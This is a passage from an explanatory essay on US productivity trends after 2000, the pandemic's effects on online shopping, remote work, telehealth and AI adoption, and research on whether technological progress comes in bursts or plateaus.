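| Multifactor productivity in the rest of business | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Other equipment, skills and adjustments | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |

Information technology explained the whole acceleration of the late 1990s. After 2000, its contribution fell by more than a third, while the unexplained remainder for the rest of the economy more than tripled, so economists had to look elsewhere for an explanation.

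Cost cutting was part of the reason productivity grew after 2001. The industries whose profits fell most sharply between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the following years. Firms under pressure produced similar output with fewer hours of work, which raises productivity but can't go on for long. Oliner and colleagues thought these gains were probably one-time.

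Another possibility was that companies needed several years to learn how to use the computers they had bought in the 1990s. The industry data give this little support. Industries that used computers heavily tended to have faster productivity growth in the 1990s, but not after 2000. The connection might be hidden if the delay varied a lot between industries, though that makes the idea harder to test.

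Growth then slowed from 2.9% in 2004 to 2.2% in 2005 and 1.1% in 2006, and it averaged only 1.3% from 2005 to 2018. The two strong years in that period, 2009 and 2010, came around a recession in which employers cut hours unusually sharply.

The slowdown began before the financial crisis, which many people blamed for it. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, used a statistical test to find dates when average growth changed. The test put the break at the end of 2003 or in early 2006, depending on whether he measured output by spending or by income. He also checked whether the housing and finance bubble was responsible, and found that construction, finance and natural resources slowed less than the remaining three-quarters of the economy. The sharpest declines were in industries that produced information technology or used it intensively,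 which had led the boom. Conversable Economist's *The US Productivity Slowdown After 2005* (2021), a survey of explanations, lists computers, retail and wholesale trade as the industries whose growth fell most.

Fernald concludes that information technology gave American productivity a one-time boost spread over about eight years. It lifted productivity to roughly 14% above where growth at the 1973–95 rate would have put it, and then growth returned to about that rate. Growth since 1973 had been slow except during those years, so he regards the slow rate as normal.

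The slowdown was very hard to see at the time. In March 2007, perhaps three years after the break, Oliner and colleagues estimated underlying productivity growth at 2.25%, with a range from 1.25% to 3.25%. Actual growth over the next twelve years averaged about 1.4%, close to the bottom of that range. Oliner and colleagues had the best available methods and had already noticed that growth was weakening. But as Fernald points out, productivity is so volatile that even three or four bad years needn't mean that the trend has changed.

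Economists still disagree about how to interpret the period. Gordon and Sayed (2024), in *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023*, describe 2010–19 as the slowest decade for productivity growth in US history. Robert Gordon had earlier argued that 1995–2004 was a one-off interruption of a slowdown that began in the 1970s. Others think the financial crisis did lasting damage, since firms short of money or customers cut research and delay new equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 65% of the post-2005 slowdown to multifactor productivity and 34% to slower growth in equipment per hour worked, which is consistent with this view. But the slowdown began before the crisis, and Fernald found growth about as weak in the four years before the recession as in the six years after it began. The economist Brad DeLong, writing for Equitable Growth (2014), admitted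 that people's conclusions from such data depend very much on their prior beliefs.

### Did the statistics miss the gains?

The slowdown is hard to reconcile with the new products that appeared around the same time. Facebook opened in 2004, and the iPhone went on sale in 2007, a year many people now remember as a breakthrough. Some economists therefore suspected that productivity had kept growing and that official statistics had failed to record it. This was a reasonable argument, because people spend hours a day on smartphones and social networks, which suggests they value them highly, but pay little or nothing for much of what they do there. GDP counts goods and services at their market prices, so a free service adds very little to it, even if millions of people love it.

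Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, began by working out how much the statistics would have to be missing. Productivity growth was 0.381 percentage points a quarter lower after 2004 than in the decade before. Over the 43 quarters to the third quarter of 2015, this compounds to

$$1.00381^{43} \approx 1.178,$$

so output would have been 17.8% higher without the slowdown. With a more cautious measure that covers the whole economy, he settled on $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 for every American. Internet services gave people uncounted benefits before 2004 too. To explain the slowdown, the *additional* uncounted benefit since then would have to be worth $8,400 a person.

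He then compared this sum with other evidence. Productivity also slowed in more than two dozen other rich countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that produced or used a lot of digital technology. Published estimates of what the internet is worth to users mostly came to less than a tenth of the missing output. The largest, which valued people's time online generously, reached about a third. If digital industries had produced the missing trillions, their output per worker would have had to rise by 363% in eleven years.

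His last check used national income. If companies were paying workers to make products that they then gave away, total income should exceed the total value of goods and services sold. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from high profits rather than wages.

Syverson doesn't treat any one of these checks as decisive, and the estimates of what free services are worth are especially rough. Together, the checks make it unlikely that mismeasurement explains most of the slowdown, though it could still explain some. Productivity growth had also weakened by 2005 or 2006, before the iPhone's release, so uncounted benefits from smartphones can't explain how the slowdown began.

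Smartphones did change how people communicate, find their way and pass the time, but most of that change was not in output per hour worked.

### Why effects may come years after investment

Economists were puzzling over the gap between new technology and its economic effects long before the dot-com crash. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later the economic historian Paul David replied with the example of the electric motor. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until the 1920s, when manufacturing productivity surged.

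David attributed the delay to factory design. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts that drove every machine through belts. Owners who first switched to electricity often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, so they saved some fuel but worked much as before. The big gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But this required new factories, and few owners would tear down a usable factory to build a new one.

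The analogy between computers and electricity looked good after 1995, when computers began to raise productivity growth, but it is less useful for forecasting. We can't infer from electricity's delay of about forty years how long computers should take to do the same, or how long their gains should last. Syverson notes that the gains from electricity and the combustion engine came in several waves, so a second wave from computers was possible after 2005. That may be true, but without a date for that wave, the claim is consistent with any number of slow years.

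Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later argued that the delay also distorts measured productivity, an effect they called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units of output a year. The firm buys new software, and ten of them spend a year redesigning procedures and training colleagues. Recorded output falls to 90 units for the same number of hours, because the new procedures and skills aren't counted as output. Two years later the 100 employees produce 115 units. Statisticians record a large rise in efficiency, but part of it is the return on that uncounted investment. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, which gives the curve its J shape.

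Oliner and colleagues had already found signs of this pattern around the crash. Adding an estimate of such hidden investment to the accounts raised productivity growth for 1995 to 2000 and lowered it after 2000, because firms had built these assets during the boom and then cut back. If the estimate is right, some of the surprisingly strong growth recorded in 2002 and 2003 belongs to the late 1990s. They also saw a reason to worry about later growth, since the hidden investment that might have supported it had been sluggish since 2000.

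Nobody observes the hidden assets directly. Oliner and colleagues inferred them from spending on computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred them from firms' stock market values, and estimated that counting the assets linked to computers and software would make multifactor productivity about 16% higher by 2017. Share prices are a risky guide for the years around 2000, when a firm's market value could reflect years of reorganisation or just investors' enthusiasm for a fashionable name.

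The economist Carlota Perez has a much broader theory in which the crash plays a role. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting roughly half a century. Each begins with an installation period, when investors pour money into a new technology and its infrastructure until a bubble forms and bursts. Governments and firms then adapt during a turning point. In the deployment period that follows, the rest of the economy puts the infrastructure to use and the benefits spread widely. She dates the current revolution from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, and placed the dot-com crash at the end of its installation period.

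Several events after 2001 fit Perez's account. The bubble had left behind far more fibre than anyone needed, and broadband spread while the companies that had laid the fibre went bankrupt. EconoFact notes that Google and later Facebook found a way to make money from large online audiences through advertising, which most dot-coms had never managed. Perez's account also explains how investment could collapse while use kept growing, which a single growth curve for "technology" can't explain.

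Critics object that Perez fitted the periods after the fact. She had only a handful of revolutions to work with, and she chose their starting dates and turning points knowing how each had gone. The turning point has no fixed length, which makes the theory very hard to refute. After the 2008 financial crisis, Perez argued that the crashes of 2000 and 2008 were two parts of the same turning point. Perhaps they were, but the theory had not predicted two crashes. Someone who relied on it in 2002 would have expected widespread gains once the economy had adjusted, and would have taken the rapid productivity growth of the next two years as confirmation, just before the slowdown began.

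## The pandemic years, 2020 to 2022

In March and April 2020 governments closed shops, offices and schools across much of the world. People who had long been able to shop, work or see a doctor online now had little choice but to do so, and executives and consultants soon said that years of change had happened in weeks. Such claims are usually hard to check, but these are easier to check because the shock had a clear starting date and hit many countries at once, and there are now six years of data on what lasted.

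### Two years, five years, ten years

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in late April 2020 that the company had seen "two years' worth of digital transformation in two months". According to Microsoft's *2 years of digital transformation in 2 months*, Teams had handled more than 200 million meeting participants in a single day that month. In May, the McKinsey consultants Baig, Hall and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The COVID-19 recovery will be digital* that consumers and businesses had "vaulted five years forward" in about eight weeks. Another McKinsey briefing, *The quickening*, put the advance at ten years in 90 days.

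The first two claims don't specify a measure. The third uses online shopping's share of US retail, but its chart ends in the first quarter of 2020. Most American lockdowns began only in the last two weeks of that quarter. The official share for the whole quarter was 11.9%, up from 11.2% the quarter before.

McKinsey's *How COVID-19 has pushed companies over the technology tipping point* gives a better-documented estimate, from a survey of executives that summer. On average, the executives said that 58% of their dealings with customers were digital in July 2020, up from 36% in December 2019. McKinsey called this three years of progress, measured against the average pace from 2017 to 2019. But progress had been uneven in those years too. The share stayed at 20% from mid-2017 to mid-2018, then rose by 16 points in the next year and a half.

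By December 2020, Noah Smith's essay "Techno-optimism for the 2020s" and Caleb Watney's "Cracks in the Great Stagnation" had both suggested that the long slowdown in innovation might be ending. Both hedged, and relied more on vaccines, clean energy and other new science than on video calls. Later versions were bolder. In 2023 RealClearPolicy's *You Are Not Destined to Live in Quiet Times* promoted the view that COVID and AI together had largely refuted the idea that American progress was ending.

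### Online shopping came early, then waited

The table compares online shopping's actual share of retail sales with two trend lines to test whether the pandemic pulled growth forward from later years. The actual shares come from the U.S. Census Bureau, the last of them from its *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). Both trend lines start from the 11.2% share at the end of 2019 and continue the growth of the previous five years. One adds the same number of percentage points each year, and the other grows by the same percentage each year.

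| Second quarter of | Actual online share of US retail | Trend at +0.92 points a year | Trend at +11% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16.3% | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| 2021 | 14.6% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| 2022 | 14.2% | 13.5% | 14.6% |
| 2023 | 15.3% | 14.4% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 16.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| 2025 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 20.0% |
| 2026 | 17.1% | 17.2% | 22.3% |

This looks very much like a pull-forward. The share jumped by five points in half a year, then stayed between 14.2% and 15.0% for eleven quarters while the old trend caught up. It did not pass its 2020 peak until the third quarter of 2025. The straight line fits the 2025 and 2026 figures almost perfectly, which is partly luck. The share has been below the exponential line since 2022 and is now five points below it, so anyone who expected constant percentage growth would call the years after 2020 a slowdown rather than a return to normal.

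The same choice of baseline explains how "five years" and "ten years" could both seem right in mid-2020. At 0.92 points a year, the jump equalled about five and a half years of growth. But online shopping had grown more slowly in its early days, and the technology policy think tank ITIF (2022) puts the average gain from 1998 to 2019 at 0.49 points a year. At that rate, the jump equalled more than ten years of growth. The jump was smaller when measured over the full year. In *Boxes, trucks and bikes* (May 2021), the analyst Benedict Evans left out things like petrol and restaurant meals and estimated that 2020 had added 12 to 18 months of growth.

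In Mosaic Ventures' *Back to the trend line?*, Evans points out that the dollar value of American online sales never fell back. The online share of retail sales fell because people returned to physical shops and spent heavily there. Shoppers did not abandon the web, although inflation accounted for some of the growth in online sales. Recent figures also need care, since in November 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau raised its unadjusted share for the second quarter from 16.4% to 17.1%. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports that, by the revised figures, nearly 18 cents of each retail dollar went online in the third quarter, which might put the share slightly above the straight line.

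The pattern also appeared outside the United States. *Back to Trend* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022) used Mastercard transactions from 47 economies to track the online share of card spending from January 2018 to April 2023, and extended each economy's 2018–2019 trend for comparison. At the peak, the online share was on average 57% higher than in 2019. By April 2023 it was 16% higher, about one point more than the earlier trend predicted.

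Two years of data is a short basis for a trend projected over more than three years, and individual economies varied widely around the average. In the same units, Bahrain was 60 points above its trend and Somalia was 46 below. When the researchers weighted economies by spending, about a fifth of the peak's excess remained, but they still found no general move to a permanently higher path.

Sectors varied as well. Restaurants and bars took 7% of their card revenue online in 2019 and 33% at the peak. In January 2022 an earlier version of the study, summarised in Cavallo (2022), still found a longer-lasting shift in restaurants and retail. Fifteen months later both were below their old trends, with exceptions such as drug stores, clothing and electrical appliances. Early in the pandemic, Evans wrote in *The ecommerce surge* that some of the growth would have happened later anyway and some was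 an experiment that wouldn't last. Evans expected it to become clear which was which within about six months, but it took closer to two years.

The online share of spending fell after its initial jump, although many people had expected the jump to last because lockdowns forced customers and shops to learn new skills. Alcedo and colleagues tested this explanation by tracking the share of active customers who had ever bought online and the share of active firms that had ever sold online. Both kept rising while the online share of spending fell, so a lack of skill probably hadn't held online shopping back. The test isn't strong, because a count of people who have ever done something nearly always rises. Online spending had risen most where tight restrictions coincided with generous government payments, and both the restrictions and the payments ended.

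### Shopify's bet

Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, based its hiring plans on the expectation that the jump in online shopping would last. On 26 July 2022 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that the company would lay off about 1,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Insight DIY's *Shopify Cuts Workforce By Ten Percent* reprints the letter, in which Lütke explains the mistake unusually clearly.

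Lütke wrote that online shopping had grown steadily and predictably before the pandemic, and that the surge could have been either temporary or "a new normal". Shopify bet that online shopping's share of retail spending would "permanently leap ahead by 5 or even 10 years". Lütke couldn't know this at the time, but reasoned that the company had to expand to match in case it was true. By 2022 the share was back to roughly where it would have been had the earlier trend continued, and he wrote that he "got this wrong".

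We can quantify the bet by extending the straight-line trend. A permanent five-year leap would have raised the online share to about 18% by mid-2022, and a ten-year leap to almost 23%. The actual share was 14.2%, between the two trend lines in the table, so Lütke's diagnosis was accurate.

His reasoning in 2020 was better than the outcome suggests. If turning merchants away costs more than hiring too many people, a company should expand even when it thinks a lasting leap is unlikely. But that justifies only some expansion. A company should build for the whole leap only if it thinks the leap is probable or that it can easily reverse the hiring.

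Shopify had little warning from its own sales, which grew by 86% in 2020 and 57% in 2021, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). Online shopping's share of American retail, however, slipped slightly during 2021. AT&T's managers had made a similar error in 2000, when they mistook their own traffic growth for the internet's. The Logic reported that Shopify set out in 2021 to double its engineering staff, and that by the day of the letter its shares had fallen 82% from their peak the previous November.

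Other companies had expanded on the same expectation. Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Cuts Workforce 10% as Ecommerce Demand Cools* notes that Amazon delayed or cancelled 16 American warehouses that July. In May 2023 Shopify cut roughly another 20% of its workforce and sold its logistics business (Ross, 2023, *Important team and business changes*).

### Working from home stayed

Forecasters who expected a permanent leap were right about home working. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023), in *The Evolution of Work from Home*, estimate that Americans worked less than half a percent of paid days at home in 1965 and 7% in 2019. The share reached 61.5% in May 2020 and fell to 28% by June 2023, four times the 2019 level. It has changed little since. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, put it at 26% in July 2026.

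Home working overshot for as long as the emergency lasted, then settled at a higher level than before the pandemic. Barrero and colleagues describe the increase as equivalent to almost 40 years of earlier growth, but that figure depends heavily on the method. At the average pace since 1965, the move from 7% to 26% would have taken about 150 years if growth is measured in percentage points a year, or about 25 years if it is measured as a constant percentage rate.

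The pandemic has not so far raised the growth rate of home working, which has edged down since 2023. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023) had predicted faster growth than before, because companies were now developing better tools for it. Among people with a four-year degree, home working fell from 34.8% of paid days in 2023 to 30.8% in the first part of 2026, and among people who had not gone beyond high school, it fell from 20.1% to 19.1%. Barrero and colleagues reasonably call this "stabilizing", though it is not the growth they forecast.

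Home working lasted, unlike the jump in online shopping. Barrero and colleagues argue that this was because the pandemic was a mass experiment. Employers had doubted that people could work well from home, and no single firm could easily find out while its suppliers and customers were still in their offices. In the pandemic, many firms tried it at the same time. Most workers turned out to be more productive at home than they had expected, and those who exceeded their expectations the most had employers who planned the most home working after the pandemic. Places with longer and stricter lockdowns also ended up with more home working.

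Shoppers, by contrast, already knew what buying online was like after twenty years of doing it. They learned much less from lockdowns, so they had little reason to change their minds about it when shops reopened. No study cited here tests this comparison directly, but it fits both sets of results.

The mass shift to remote work in 2020 would have failed in 2000, when Zoom, Teams, Slack and Dropbox did not exist and almost nobody had broadband at home. By 2018 more than 70% of American adults had broadband, partly because adoption kept growing through the quiet years after the dot-com crash. So the burst of 2020 was largely an increase in the use of technology that engineers had finished and installed years earlier.

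### Telehealth and the metaverse

Remote medical appointments went through a more extreme version of the same cycle. The US Department of Health and Human Services counted about 840,000 of them under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, in 2019, and 52.7 million in 2020. In the second quarter of 2020, nearly half of the patients in traditional Medicare had at least one. By the end of 2023, the quarterly share had fallen to about one in eight, but remote appointments were still far more common than in 2019, especially in mental health care.

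The main barrier to remote visits had been legal. Before the pandemic, Medicare paid for them mostly in rural areas and usually required the patient to travel to a clinic to take the call. The government suspended those rules in March 2020, and Congress has repeatedly extended the suspension. If the rules came back, much of the lasting increase in remote visits could disappear, even though the technology would be just as good.

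The metaverse was a proposed network of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets to work, shop and meet. It had no such record of use, but after a year and a half of video calls the idea seemed less strange. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. In February 2022, the research firm Gartner predicted that a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026.

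Nothing close to that happened. In October 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. Meta had originally aimed for 500,000 by the end of the year. Even if ordinary online games count towards Gartner's forecast, Roblox, one of the largest, had about 150 million daily users in late 2025, less than 2% of the world's population. Meta's division for virtual and augmented reality lost about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024.

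Investment in the metaverse kept growing although people had hardly begun to use it, the reverse of what happened after the dot-com crash, when investment collapsed but internet use kept growing. Zuckerberg's ten-year deadline has not passed, but there is no sign yet of the growth he needed.

### Productivity rose and fell back

If the economy really had jumped ahead by several years, output per hour should have risen and stayed up, and at first it seemed to. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) reports that productivity in the American business sector grew 4.1% in 2020, compared with an average of 1.1% a year from 2010 to 2019. At the time, people attributed this to more online shopping, digital workplaces, and the closure of weak businesses, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Productivity then fell at annualised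 rates of 7.4% and 4.1% in the first two quarters of 2022.

Most of this can be explained by changes in who was working, which affect average productivity. Suppose an economy has 50 engineers who each produce $60 an hour and 50 waiters who each produce $20. The average is $40. If 20 of the waiters lose their jobs, the average rises 12.5% to $45, although no one is producing more per hour. When the restaurants reopen and hire the waiters back, the average returns to $40.

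Fernald and Li (2022) found that less educated and less experienced workers were the most likely to lose their jobs in the 2008–09 recession. Fewer hours of work also left more equipment for each remaining hour. They then used the usual relationship between unemployment and productivity to predict productivity during the pandemic. The prediction matched the initial surge accurately and the reversal roughly, a surprisingly good fit for a simple equation in such an odd recession. Lincoln Daily News' *Pandemic's impact on U.S. productivity may be a wash, research shows* quotes their conclusion that the economy's long-run growth rate was still between 1.5% and 1.75%.

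Later data support them. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity During and Since the Pandemic* (2024), productivity in mid-2024 was only just above its slow pre-pandemic trend. There was little reason to expect working from home to raise it much. Barrero and colleagues associate fully remote work with about 10% lower productivity, and find no effect from splitting the week between home and office. Employers like these arrangements because they save on office space and help with recruitment.

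Productivity has grown faster since then. It rose by 2.0% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group, and by 2.1% in 2025, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Three good years don't yet establish a new trend. The digital investments of 2020 could explain the improvement if they took years to raise productivity, but it began three years after the shock, when other causes were also at work.

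### Vaccines that took eleven months and thirty years

The COVID vaccines drew wide attention, but few people had noticed the earlier work that made them possible. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days and injected its first volunteer on 16 March. On 2 December, less than eleven months after the genome was published, Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop in the 1960s.

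Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The patient's cells follow these instructions to make a harmless piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Researchers had shown in 1990 that mice injected with mRNA produced a protein, but the molecule caused inflammation and broke down quickly. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that a small chemical change to mRNA prevented much of the inflammation. Other groups spent years developing tiny fat particles that could carry such molecules into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved the first drug to use these particles. Researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had meanwhile worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine.

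Progress on mRNA vaccines was much steadier when measured by problems solved than by approvals, which stayed at zero for thirty years and then jumped within one month. The last stage was still exceptionally fast, for reasons that don't carry over to normal years. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was so widespread that enough trial participants were infected within months to produce a result. Moderna's next mRNA vaccine, for RSV, another respiratory virus, was not approved in the US until May 2024.

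### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

AI advanced quickly in these years, but most people did not find out until the pandemic was nearly over. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model, which is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. It had 175 billion adjustable values, over 100 times as many as its 2019 predecessor. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, answer questions or write passable prose without further training. It impressed researchers and programmers, but other people mostly couldn't try it because OpenAI kept a waiting list for direct access until November 2021.

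The second big result came on 30 November 2020, from a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding it in a laboratory can take months or years. The organisers score predictions from 0 to 100. On the hardest class of proteins, the best entry's median score stayed at around 40 or below through 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold system raised it to almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. By July 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for over 200 million proteins, while laboratories had worked out about 190,000. The result made headlines and gave biologists a new everyday tool, but the public had nothing to use. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

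Language models kept improving after GPT-3. On MMLU, a common multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, random guessing scores 25% and GPT-3 scored 44%. In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 68%, with less than half as many parameters but far more training text. In January 2022 OpenAI had shown that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of the full GPT-3, which often failed to follow users' instructions. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot and several image generators also came out in these two years and gained keen users among programmers and artists.

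On 30 November 2022, two years to the day after the AlphaFold announcement, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website. It gained a million users in five days, and analysts at UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022 and had been selling access to closely related models for months. The sudden change was mainly in who could use a language model and how easily.

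GPT-3 was too erratic in 2020 for OpenAI to have had the same success just by putting it on a website. Training on human feedback later fixed a good part of that. The model improved throughout the thirty months, but almost all of the visible change came in the last month.

### A burst in use, a lull in use

ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, when there was reason to doubt that the technology boom had been real. The Nasdaq fell by a third that year. On 9 November, three weeks before the release, Meta announced that it would cut 11,000 jobs, and Zuckerberg told staff that he, like many others, had expected the surge in online activity to be permanent.

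The case for calling these years a burst rests mainly on 2020. Tens of millions of people changed how they worked within weeks, and a good share never changed back. No year of the dot-com boom altered daily routines so abruptly. Nadella's claim of two years' change in two months understated the shift to home working, and for a few months the figures partly supported even the bolder claims about online shopping.

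The case for a lull is strongest for 2021 and 2022, when online shopping's share of retail stopped growing, home working and telehealth fell from their peaks, and productivity lost its earlier gains. The online share of American shopping had already begun to slip a year into the pandemic, when Telangana Today reported Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that digital adoption was still accelerating. His claim may still have been true of Microsoft's customers.

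The AI frontier moved a long way in 2020 and kept moving through the two years that look flat on the adoption charts, so neither description fits AI. Lockdowns pushed people towards existing tools but had no obvious bearing on how fast researchers could make new ones. Zoom's popularity in 2020 matched the pace of AI research only by accident, and it would have been badly wrong to infer a slowdown in that research from Shopify's redundancies in July 2022.

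## What larger samples show about bursts and plateaus

People remember the dot-com boom, the crash and the pandemic because those years were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often technologies surge or stall. Several researchers have studied larger samples, including scientific records, electronic components, ships, bridges and the costs of dozens of products. Most find that progress is uneven. But the researchers measure different things, and some chose their cases because progress already looked uneven.

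### Records in nine fields

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconducting materials, protein structures, AI tests, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. The smallest dataset comes from laboratory experiments in which volunteers took turns improving a wheel. Every attempt has a score, such as the temperature at which a material superconducts. Yin and Wang ordered the attempts at each task and marked those that beat all earlier ones. These records trace the task's frontier, and the waiting time is the number of attempts from one record to the next.

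Waiting times varied enormously in all nine fields. Records came in clusters, and most attempts fell within a few very long waits. The chance of a wait of $w$ attempts was roughly proportional to $w^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 2 and 3. This chance falls slowly as $w$ grows, so extremely long waits were much more common than they would be if every attempt had the same chance of success.

In all nine fields, the number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than pure luck would predict. If every attempt is an independent draw from the same range of quality, the thousandth attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being the best so far. A task then gets about 7 records in its first 1,000 attempts and only 2 or 3 more in the next 9,000. If every attempt instead has a fixed chance of beating the record, ten times as many attempts bring ten times as many records.

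The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one usually took. In both of the simple cases above, by contrast, the time since the last record is irrelevant. The clustering also meant that some tasks had far more records than the average for their field and others far fewer.

Part of this could come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Tasks that are nearly impossible to improve on will have long waits both before and after any given point, even if the chance of success on each task never changes. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who knows only how long a task has stalled should expect a longer wait the longer the stall has lasted. But this correlation alone doesn't show whether a stall causes further stalling.

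The sample is also unbalanced, because 85% of the attempts came from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Yin and Wang analysed each field separately, so Kaggle doesn't dominate the results for the others, but the AI data contain only about 27 attempts per task. Contests also have fixed rules and a deadline, unlike work on most technologies. Yin and Wang acknowledge that it is hard to confirm the exact mathematical form of waiting times from data like these.

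### Why a long wait predicts a longer one

Yin and Wang explain the clustering with a model that has two kinds of innovation, radical and incremental. In the model, a solution has many components, each scored between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of those scores. A radical attempt discards the existing solution and draws a new random score for every component. An incremental attempt starts from the best solution so far and redraws the score of one component. Innovators keep working on that component until they improve it, then move on to the next.

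Right after a record, innovators turn to a component that nobody has refined yet. Its current version is probably mediocre, so they can often improve it quickly and set another record. But if a hundred attempts to improve the same component have failed, its current version is probably very good, and the next attempt will probably fail too.

Let $n$ be the number of attempts so far and $Q$ the number since the last record. The chance that none of the next $w$ attempts sets a record is approximately

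$$P(\text{no record in the next } w \text{ attempts}) \approx \frac{1}{1+w/n} \times \frac{1}{1+w/Q}.$$

The second factor covers incremental attempts. Suppose the current version of a component has outperformed $Q$ alternatives and $w$ more will be tried. Each attempt, old or new, is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that none of the new ones beats the current version is about $Q/(Q+w)$, or $1/(1+w/Q)$. The first factor applies the same reasoning to radical attempts, which have to beat everything tried since the task began.

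When a task has had 1,000 attempts and 20 more are coming, the chance of a new record depends on how recently the last one was set. If the last record was 20 attempts ago, the chance of no new record is $0.98 \times 0.50 = 0.49$. If it was 200 attempts ago, the chance is $0.98 \times 0.91 = 0.89$. The chance of a new record in those 20 attempts is therefore about one in two in the first case and one in nine in the second.

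Very long waits are also fairly common in this model. The first task has a 7.6% chance of going another 200 attempts without a record. If every attempt had the same chance of setting a record and the typical wait were unchanged, that chance would be about 0.07%.

The share of radical attempts cancels out of the formula, so the main predictions are the same whether innovators try something radical rarely or half the time. This helps explain why such different fields look alike. It also means that we can infer almost nothing about how much radical work a field does from the timing of its records.

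### Attempts, years and the size of records

The formula is based on the number of attempts, so a calendar forecast also requires knowing how often attempts are made. Suppose the task that last had a record 200 attempts ago receives 20 attempts a year. Its chance of a record in the next year is 11%. If more people join in and raise the rate to 200 attempts a year, the chance rises to 58%. Lulls can therefore get shorter in a field where the number of attempts per year is growing, even if each record takes more attempts than the one before.

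This matters most where effort is growing quickly. Yin and Wang found that the current lull tends to take up a roughly constant share of all attempts so far. If that share is a fifth, the lull has lasted two years in a field that has made the same number of attempts every year for a decade, but only about four months in a field whose total number of attempts doubles every year.

Yin and Wang also count records without regard to their size, so a 0.1% improvement and a doubling each count as one. A field could improve more from one large record in a decade than from small records every month. Their results therefore don't measure how fast performance grows.

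The rules of a contest also affect how often entrants set records. In a series of programming contests, the organisers at first showed every solution to all entrants, but later hid solutions for the first two days of each contest. Entrants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see each other's solutions as they did over the same length of time when they couldn't. This fits the model, because entrants can only refine the best solution if they can see it. Yin and Wang expect the same of openly shared AI research, though they don't test it. The extra records may have been mostly small tweaks, so the result doesn't establish that open contests finish with better solutions.

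In closed contests, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts already made. An outsider could easily conclude that progress had become almost impossible, even though the leader was still improving steadily.

### Electronic components, year by year

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, measured the size of each gain by calendar year. They tracked features such as the clock speed of memory chips across 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors. For each feature, they defined the frontier as the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached, and did not lower it if later products were worse. They called any rise of more than about 26% an advance, and a run of consecutive years with advances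 an episode.

In 29 features studied closely, 49 of the 63 episodes lasted a single year. Moving the threshold hardly changed the result. In three-year periods that began with an advance and had data for all three years, the first year supplied an average of 79.3% of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale), compared with the 33% that steady growth would give.

Both figures partly reflect how M'Hamdi and Jeong selected the years, so they are weaker evidence for bursts than they seem. A three-year period entered the second calculation only if its first year was unusually good, so that year was bound to supply a large share. We should also expect any rare event to occur mostly in single-year episodes. In a wider set of 204 features, advances occurred in 11% of years. If they fell at random at that rate, 89% of episodes would last one year, which is more than the 78% in the smaller set. M'Hamdi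 and Jeong note that they have not yet compared their results with a model of smooth progress or of rare random events.

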